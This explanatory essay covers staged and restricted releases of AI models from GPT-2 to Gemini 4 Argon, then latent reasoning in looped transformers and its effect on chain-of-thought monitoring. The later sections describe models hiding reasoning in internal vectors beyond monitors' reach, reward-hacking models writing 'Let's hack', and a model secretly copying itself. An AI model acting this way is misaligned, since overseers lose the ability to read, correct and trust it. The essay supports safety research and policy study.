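Limits on the number of copies work only while a developer controls every copy, and publishing a model's weights ends that control. Some developers have looked for a compromise that lets people use a new model while others study its effects. In a staged release, the developer makes a system available in steps, by size, function or group of users, and studies the effects between steps. OpenAI tried this with GPT-2 in 2019. A research-only label or licence permits people to study a system but not to use it in products. Meta tried this with LLaMA in 2023, and Microsoft with VibeVoice in 2025.

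### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions but published only the smallest. In a statement quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), it said it was withholding the others because of concerns about "malicious applications of the technology". These concerns were about fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abusive social media posts.

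| Parameters | Release in 2019 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | The first paper on GPT-2 |
| 355 million | May | Sample texts from all four versions |
| 774 million | August | The first edition of its report on the release |
| 1.5 billion | November | The final report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains the reasoning. Larger models generally wrote more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the larger ones. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. The sample texts published in May let other researchers start building detectors for the two largest models while OpenAI was still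 withholding those models.

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 between the release stages. Each signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, a secure way to generate text from it, or both. Kreps and McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and showed them to readers. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles.

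A large disinformation campaign would not select each article by hand, so Kreps and McCain repeated the study with a fully automatic process. The largest version still did better than the 774-million-parameter version, but the gain was smaller than the one between the 355-million and 774-million versions. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The smaller gain made the final stage easier to justify, since the largest version added little to what people could already download. It also suggests that the August release was the riskier decision.

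The evidence on detection was mixed. A simple program based on the frequency of words and word pairs correctly identified 88% of texts for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest; guessing would score 50%. A stronger detector, built by training another language model for the task, reached about 95% on the largest version. Accuracy was lower on short texts and passed 90% only at around 70 words.

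Even 95% accuracy is less useful when machine-written texts are rare. OpenAI tested the detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts. If GPT-2 instead wrote one in every hundred posts on a website, and the detector was right about 95% of each kind, it would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six accusations would be false. A platform could do better by judging whole accounts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, found that one existing detector missed most texts from versions of GPT-2 trained on extremist writing but hardly ever mislabelled human ones. With so few false flags, an account with even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would deserve suspicion.

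OpenAI also monitored public forums where people had organised disinformation or abuse before. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but this had declined by mid-May. It found no direct misuse, no significant sharing of malicious code, and few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. This was reasonable evidence about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it revealed little about governments and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan their operations on public forums.

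Meanwhile, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could build one. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the design and motivated people could reproduce the model.

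In its August *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest version, but it set no threshold for either. By November other organisations had released larger language models. According to *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to provide "a test case of a full staged release process". Withholding the largest version for the last few months therefore probably prevented little misuse, but it produced most of the evidence about that version.

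OpenAI was cautiously optimistic in its final report, citing minimal evidence of misuse, useful applications such as completing code and correcting grammar, and what it had learned from its partners. But OpenAI chose the partners, weighed their findings and made the decision, whereas an independent panel had reviewed the SPICE balloon. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board could remove that worry.

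### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version did better on most benchmarks than GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large. A small model with that ability was attractive to researchers who could not afford large clusters of computers, and just as attractive to other users.

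Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only and required approval to download the weights. Applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories filled in a form, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants received the weights to run on their own computers.

About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server Meta could shut down to stop the copying. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it could no longer control who had the model. Every approved applicant had been able to copy the whole model, so one careless applicant was enough to defeat the approval process.

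Model weights had leaked before. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The licence still had some effect after the leak. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, for less than $600. They barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence required it. Companies with customers and lawyers had good reason to obey the licence, so other groups set out to train similar models from scratch that companies could use legally.

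An anonymous spammer had no such reason to obey the licence. Meta would have had to discover the misuse, identify the person and bring a case, probably after the harm. The research-only label could therefore delay commercial products but did little to stop the people access control should have kept out. Meta dropped the non-commercial condition in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it in products.

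### VibeVoice

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that turns a written script into up to 90 minutes of spoken conversation among as many as four speakers. Anyone could download it without applying. The weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Microsoft intended them for research only, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*. Microsoft's documentation recommended against commercial or real-world applications without further testing and development, but it did not ban commercial use.

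Realistic synthetic speech makes fraud easier because a caller can sound like a relative or a manager. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reports that Microsoft barred people from using VibeVoice for impersonation, disinformation and live deepfakes, such as changing a voice during a call. Each recording was also supposed to include a spoken notice that AI had generated it and a hidden watermark for tracing it. Unlike a rule about use, these safeguards can help a listener whom the speaker intends to deceive. But people who run the model on their own computers can try to remove the safeguards, or cut the notice out of the recording.

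The original release lasted less than two weeks. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) reported in a note on the project's GitHub page that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, and that it had removed the code. It gave no examples, so outsiders could not tell how serious the misuse was or whether the safeguards had helped. Microsoft had at first said the page was disabled until the company was confident, which implied a condition for reopening it.

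By then other people had made copies. A community version dates from 4 September, and users re-uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. The community version's maintainers later added support for further training, which let users adapt the model to a new voice. The withdrawal made the official version harder to get but left copies that Microsoft did not maintain and could not correct.

Microsoft took a narrower approach with its next release, VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model published in December 2025 that speaks as text arrives. People could download the working model, but to reduce the risk of deepfakes, Microsoft supplied the voices in a ready-made format and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. It therefore kept some control over custom voices, the function most useful for impersonation.

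### Four means of restriction

Developers restricted these releases in four ways, often in combination. The methods differ in how a developer enforces them and in what the developer can still change after release.

| Means | What makes people comply | Can the developer relax it? | Can the developer tighten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the documentation | Goodwill | Yes, by rewriting it | Only for people who read and follow the new text |
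| Licence | The threat of legal action | Yes, with new terms | For new versions; often not for copies people already have |
| Control of access | Identity checks, passwords and monitoring | Yes, by admitting more people | Yes, if the model stays on computers the developer controls; no, if users have the weights |
| Withholding the weights | The security of the developer's computers | Yes, by publishing them | No, once anyone outside has a copy |

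A developer can relax all four at any time, but it can reliably tighten only its control of access, and only if it also withholds the weights. With LLaMA, Meta could reject an applicant, but it could not take the model back from one it had approved, because that applicant already had the weights. If applicants had sent their questions to a model on Meta's computers, Meta could have closed an account after the first sign of misuse.

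Keeping a model on the developer's own computers makes outside research harder. Someone who can only send questions to a model cannot easily examine its internal vectors, test what happens when its safeguards are removed, or repeat an experiment after the developer has replaced the model. OpenAI gave some GPT-2 partners the model itself so that they could, for example, study how further training changes it. Keeping the model in-house lets the developer correct a bad release, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the developer for evidence about whether the release was bad.

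Withholding a model only gains time, because other groups can build something similar, as the students who replicated GPT-2 did. The amount of time gained depends on how far ahead the model's developer is.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws the model had found, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash any machine running OpenBSD. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It withheld the weights and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

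The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners initially had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic later let them share these findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed the usual rules for responsible disclosure.

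Before a wider release, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. In June, however, it gave access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access.

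Anthropic therefore based the June expansion on a different kind of evidence from the kind it required for general release. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Waiting would have left defenders less prepared. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* pointed out that partners had patched only 14% of the critical flaws, that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's claims, and that unauthorised users had already gained access once. More partners would find more flaws, and intruders would have more partners' passwords to exploit.

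The model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so they could shut out outsiders who got in. Governments can also use this control to restrict access. The United States at one point issued a directive to suspend all access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and to the related Fable 5. By 21 August Anthropic was again widening access and offered Mythos 5 through its code-scanning product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

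In October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with a second scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers covering newer Mythos models and the company's Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity; secure login; no default limit on users |
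| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Evidence of a testing record; background checks; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Review with the US government; up to 25 users |

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. Security firms need separate approval to use the models on a client's behalf. Existing Glasswing partners moved into the Specialized tier.

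Anthropic supported the change with a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each operation five times under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

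According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), this made Anthropic confident that it could share these abilities safely. The results are good evidence that the safeguards distinguish between the tiers. They also show how much depends on vetting, because the success rate under Red Team Access was almost the same as the model's 67.6% with no safeguards. A dishonest organisation that passed the checks could use almost all of the model's abilities until someone noticed, and a simulated operation cannot measure how often the checks fail.

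The expansion continued on 30 November, when Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) that verified public-sector teams in the United States could use Mythos 5.2 on a cloud service built for sensitive government work.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. When it announced the model on 30 September 2026, it gave access mainly to members of its Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes members as high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, who get a head start in repairing their systems. Google vets the organisations, admits only approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

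*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough. About two weeks later, Google opened it to developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers of its Pro and Ultra plans, the cheaper of which costs $20 a month in the United States. Free users still had no access.

Press accounts of the wider release barely explain what convinced Google to go ahead. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports the company's figures from its own use of the model, including a 35% rise in code submitted with the help of AI agents and a fall of nearly a third in changes that engineers had to undo. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* mentions quicker answers and a strong benchmark score. These are reasons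 to want the model, but they are little evidence about misuse. Two weeks is also a short time to study the effects on society, which should take at least weeks and sometimes years according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Defenders may have had enough time to find some of their most urgent flaws, though probably not to repair them all.

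## Latent reasoning in research, and the advice on using it

When Google vetted the first users of Gemini 4 Argon, it controlled who could use a finished model. Much earlier in development, the choice of architecture affects how much of a model's reasoning anyone can read. Researchers have built models that do more of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of text. They call this latent reasoning, and critics often call it "neuralese". In July 2025, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta advised developers to consider how such a design might make models harder to oversee.

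### How a model can reason without writing

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down within the stack. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the model has layers, such as more than four steps for a four-layer model, some intermediate result has to return to a lower layer.

With ordinary chain of thought, the vectors pass through layers 1 to 4, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The token then enters at layer 1, and the four layers run again. Attention can draw on what each layer computed for earlier tokens, but only the token passes from layer 4 back to layer 1. It carries very little information, at most 16 bits if the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens.

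Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", leaves out the token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A marker after the question switches the model to a latent mode. The vectors pass through the four layers, and the vector from layer 4 goes straight back into layer 1 as the next input. The researchers usually fixed the number of these latent thoughts in advance, and after the last one a second marker switches the model back to writing. With six latent thoughts, the four-layer model would go through 28 layers in a row before the first word of its answer, because it needs six passes to produce the vectors and a seventh to use the last one.

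A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before the software picks each token. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the middle two of four layers run three times, so the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The serial depth, which is the number of layers the model goes through before it must write something down, follows a simple formula:

serial depth = layers before the loop + (looped layers × repetitions) + layers after the loop

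In the example, this gives 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8. An ordinary model with eight layers would have the same serial depth but would store weights for twice as many layers.

| | Written chain of thought | Coconut | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What returns to a lower layer | A token | The last layer's vector | The vector at the end of the loop |
| Layers between written tokens in the four-layer model | 4 | 28, with six latent thoughts | 8, with three repetitions |
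| Space used in the model's context | One position per token | One position per latent thought | None for the extra loops |

The looped model still writes a token after every eight layers, so an overseer can read its chain of thought as before, although the model may do more computation between tokens. Coconut can replace whole sentences of written reasoning with hidden states, which an overseer can't read as text.

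### Coconut against written reasoning

Nobody has examples of good reasoning in vectors to train a model on, so Hao and colleagues started from written examples. The model first learned to solve problems in words. They then replaced the first written step with one or two latent thoughts, then the second step as well, and so on. They scored the model only on the text that remained, so the vectors had to help with what came next but did not have to encode the missing sentences.

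They trained GPT-2 in this way on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains school maths word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain logic puzzles about invented categories, such as whether Tom is a "lempus" or a "scrompus". In ProsQA, the model has to search through many statements for a chain that leads to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
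|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only, with no reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages as Coconut, but no latent thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Latent thoughts from the start, with no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut did clearly worse than written reasoning at mathematics, though it took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26. It did far better than written reasoning on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues think a vector can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one. After the first latent thought in one puzzle, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which followed from a different first step.

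A model that went through the same training stages without any latent thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA (fourth row of the table), which weakens this explanation. Most of the advantage on ProsQA seems to come from gradually removing the written steps. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation may not be what limits a model on these puzzles. GSM8k is better evidence for the latent thoughts themselves, because they raised the score from 21.6% to 34.1%.

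The method helped less with larger models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 31.7% on GSM8k with the method, up from 26.0% when it gave only an answer without written reasoning. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same comparison showed a rise from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have already had so much training on language that switching to vectors is harder. Adding more latent thoughts did not reliably help. With three for each written step instead of two, GPT-2's accuracy fell slightly and its training became unstable.

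### From the Universal Transformer to Huginn

Looping is older than Coconut. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied a single block of computation repeatedly to every position in a text. One version had a halting mechanism that let the model stop early on easy words. They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks in which a model reads a short story and answers a question about it. With the larger training set and all tasks learned together, an ordinary transformer had an average error rate of 22.1%, compared with 0.29% for the looped model with halting. The looped model averaged 2.3 steps for questions that depended on one fact and 3.8 for those that depended on three.

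Halting slightly worsened translation, however, and later researchers often left it out, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied looping to a much larger language model, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. They trained it on about 800 billion tokens. Two layers turn the text into vectors, a block of four layers repeats, and two more layers produce the prediction. With 32 repetitions the serial depth is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Each repetition receives the text's vectors again, which keeps the input available throughout the loop. During training the researchers varied the number of repetitions at random, averaging about 32, so that users could later choose how much computation to use.

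Their first two large runs failed, although almost every method of controlling the size of the vectors had worked equally well in small experiments. The first run soon stalled because the loop made the vectors for all the tokens in a text nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 repetitions than after one. The third run worked after the team changed how it rescaled the vectors and lowered the learning rate, which sets how quickly the weights change. MiniMax's hybrid attention also had a fault that did not show up in small models.

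To find out what the loop contributed, Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that went through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model answered 9.0% of GSM8k problems correctly under strict marking, and the single-pass version 1.8%. At the end of its training, the looped model scored 34.8% with 32 repetitions and 0% with one, so it had clearly learned to use the loop. But the separately trained single-pass version did far less computation on each token, so comparing the two does not establish that looping is better than using the same computation for a larger ordinary model. Training the looped model, Huginn, took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters and five times as much training data, scored 61.9% on the same test.

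The model also wrote out its reasoning in that test, so looping supplemented the written steps. Geiping and colleagues call Huginn a proof of concept. They had enough computing time for only one large run, which used an untested mixture of data. They published the model, the data and the code.

### Ouro

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The group came from several universities and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The larger one runs its 48 layers four times, for a serial depth of 192.

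The team had started with eight loops but cut them to four after training became erratic. The next table compares the larger Ouro with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with about three times as many parameters. The last three tests use versions that also write a chain of thought.

| Test | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MATH500, mathematics | 90.9 | 62.3 |
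| HumanEval, programming | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| OlympiadBench, competition problems | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 52.7 | 59.1 |

These are strong results for such a small model, but four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so the saving is mostly in memory. The two models were also trained on different data, and the last stages of Ouro's pretraining contained a lot of mathematics, so the MATH500 result may be due as much to the data as to the loop.

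Zhu and colleagues separated the two causes in experiments on much smaller models. When trained to memorise invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, so looping did not help a model remember more. The researchers then set arithmetic problems with up to 24 operations, which the models had to answer without writing any steps. A model with three layers got 11.0% of the hardest problems right when it ran the layers once and 92.2% when it ran them four times. A model with 12 separate layers, which did as much computation as the three layers run four times, got 34.8%. Looping therefore seems to help a model combine what it knows, at least on artificial problems like these.

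The larger Ouro model did worse when it ran more loops than it was trained with, scoring 76.4% on OlympiadBench with four loops and 39.3% with eight. An operator therefore cannot give a model like this unlimited time to think just by raising the number of loops.

Reinforcement learning did not improve Ouro either. One difficulty was that the standard software for generating text quickly is designed for models that use the same amount of computation on every token, while Ouro can stop after fewer loops on some. Fixing the number of loops at four solved that problem, but the model still did not improve. Zhu and colleagues suspect that models this small had little left to learn after extensive training on worked examples. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies a different form of reinforcement learning to looped models, rewarding them for predicting ordinary text correctly.

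### The cost of more loops

Every loop adds computation and delays the next token. It can also use more memory, because the model normally stores separate attention results for each pass. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that too many loops can make a model impractical on devices with little memory. Researchers disagree about how far they can reduce this memory use. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the stored results from the last pass while Ouro wrote its answers, its GSM8k score hardly changed. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B, a July 2026 model that runs 22 layers twice, did worse when its developers shared stored results between passes. They stayed with two passes because a third added little and made training slower and less stable.

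*DeepLoop* (2026) explains part of the instability. The standard rules for training deep models assume that each layer has its own weights. In a looped model, a change to a layer's weights takes effect on every pass, and these effects add up if they push in the same direction. The paper therefore adjusts the strength of each layer according to the total number of layers, counting a repeated layer once for each pass. *Loop-μP* (2026) proposes a related adjustment, so that researchers could choose settings on a small looped model and reuse them on a larger one.

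It remains uncertain how looping would affect the largest models. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) lists proposed scaling laws that treat extra loops as if they were extra parameters. In some of these laws the benefit keeps growing, while in others it levels off. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses a law in which the benefit levels off, for models that activate only part of their weights for each token. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), earlier work had found that looped models predict text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same data. That work had not established an advantage when researchers choose the best model size and amount of data for a fixed computing budget. This second comparison would matter most to a company with enough memory for a larger model.

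Small trials could also have led a developer to the wrong decision. Raschka points to Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design in which the number of loops varies from token to token. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped design caught up at larger sizes and often did better. None of this published work tested a model close to the size of the leading models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first frontier model reported to use looping.

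### Reading the vectors

Nobody can read a vector as they would a written chain of thought, but researchers have had some success interpreting vectors. When Hao and colleagues converted a latent thought in a mathematics problem into its most likely words, they often got intermediate results of the calculation. Anthropic's researchers also found "spider" among the words that Claude, an ordinary model, represented internally but did not write.

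Geiping and colleagues tracked Huginn's vectors from one repetition to the next. For many tokens, the vector soon settled. For others, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it moved in a regular orbit. For a few, it drifted steadily in one direction, which might serve to count repetitions. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that other researchers have found similar settling, and also loops that repeat the stages of processing in an ordinary model.

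These patterns show something about how the models compute, but little about what they are computing. For example, someone who sees a vector moving in a circle still does not know whether the model is doing arithmetic or planning to deceive its user.

One possible remedy is to keep the vectors close to written reasoning from the start. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies alongside Coconut, trains a model so that its internal vectors at certain steps match those of a model that writes out its reasoning. This should make the vectors easier to interpret, though a model could still use them for something the written version doesn't contain.

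### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why written reasoning might be useful for safety and why developers could lose it. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and researchers from most of the leading laboratories, who wrote as individuals.

They give two reasons why a monitor might learn something from the text. The first is that models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't need to. Models that cheated in training or manipulated data have often said so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Models could stop doing this, for example if they learned that someone was reading their reasoning.

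The second reason is necessity. A long plan needs working memory to hold intermediate results. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough sequence of steps has to pass through the written tokens, because they are the only path from the upper layers back to the lower ones. A model could in principle use words in a private code, but pretraining on human text gives it a strong tendency to use them as people do. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to other computers, would probably require this kind of extended reasoning.

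Astral Codex Ten gives a rough illustration of how architecture affects this argument, using a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with a serial depth of 100 would have to write at least nine tokens along the way, a model with a depth of 200 would have to write at least four, and a model with a depth of 1,000 could write none. The real number of tokens would probably be much higher, since each one carries little information. But the example illustrates why total depth matters more than whether a model has a loop. An ordinary model with 1,000 separate layers could also work out the plan without writing any tokens, and a rule that only banned loops would not cover that model.

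Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning:

- Much more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from ordinary language.
- Rewards for the reasoning itself, for instance for being short or inoffensive, could teach a model to write text that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers.
- Training on the answers alone could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
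- New architectures could let a model do long reasoning in vectors. Their examples are Coconut and Huginn.

The first three would change what a model chooses to write, while a new architecture could remove the need to write at all.

### The objection that the text is unreliable

Some research suggests that there is little in written reasoning to protect. Hao and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote one line of reasoning and apparently used another to reach the answer. Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that latent reasoning is more faithful than text. They report that Ouro's successive internal states agreed better with its final answers than written chains of thought do, which suggests that the states produce the answers instead of justifying them afterwards. If that is right, a developer who gives up a better architecture to keep the text may be preserving a misleading account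 of how the model reasons.

Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning is incomplete, but argue that monitoring it can still catch misbehaviour that other methods miss. They recommend such monitoring only as an addition to other safeguards. They also note that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions, which a model could answer without writing anything. Such tests measure a model's propensity to write out its reasoning, and are weak evidence about tasks where it needs to. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites Emmons and others, who found that on sufficiently difficult tasks the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation.

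The reply is partly persuasive. Evidence that a monitor misses things is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a weak reason to choose a design that gives it less to read. The faithfulness that Zhu and colleagues describe is also of limited use to an overseer, who would need to understand the internal states as well as know that they produced the answer. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers, so an interest in latent reasoning is evidently compatible with concern about monitoring.

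Korbak and colleagues admit that trusting a model's text also carries a danger. If the model can do its harmful reasoning in vectors, its text may look innocent, and a company that relies on it will feel safer than it is. This danger grows as models become able to do more between tokens.

### What the advice asks of developers

Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to develop good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

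Korbak and colleagues advise that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with a new architecture whose chain of thought people cannot monitor. If developers deploy the model, they should document the decision in its system card. The researchers also want developers to weigh monitorability together with the model's other risks, its tendency to misbehave, and how well the monitors work.

The advice has no threshold and no means of enforcement. Korbak and colleagues leave the question of how much monitorability is enough to further research. They do not say how deep a model may be, who should check the developer's judgement, or what should happen if a developer ignores the advice. The panel that reviewed the SPICE balloon could recommend against a flight to councils that had the power to postpone it, but here the developer considers the question, answers it and writes the record. A company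 could follow the advice completely by adopting a looped design and explaining its reasons in a paragraph of the system card. A company that used the model only internally might publish nothing.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm promise to preserve chain of thought in its present form could rule out something better. If directly training a model's reasoning made its behaviour much safer, they think a developer might be justified in accepting a small loss of monitorability. They also had no agreed measure to base a threshold on. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* later offered one that is easy to run, in which a language model grades how legible a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

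*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) comes closer to setting a real condition. A developer that bases its safety case on reading a model's reasoning would have to keep that reasoning readable, or train another model to translate it into readable text. The developer would also have to test what dangerous things the model can do without any chain of thought, and show that the model could not cause a catastrophe in a single pass. For a looped model, those tests would have to use the largest number of loops at which the model still performs well, because more loops allow more computation in a single pass. But the condition applies only to developers that choose to make this kind of safety case.

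## GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model used recurrent depth, meaning that it looped some of its layers. Two days later OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, with results showing that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many safety researchers suspected that this was connected to the recurrent depth. Fourteen months earlier, Korbak and colleagues had advised developers to consider how a new architecture might affect monitoring. Constantin noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written that advice with some of the people who now criticised his company.

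### What OpenAI has confirmed

*The Information* relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, as Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). The article compared the technique to the one used in Huginn, a looped research model from 2025.

Pachocki replied on X within hours. He blamed "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture. He did not deny that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to the post.

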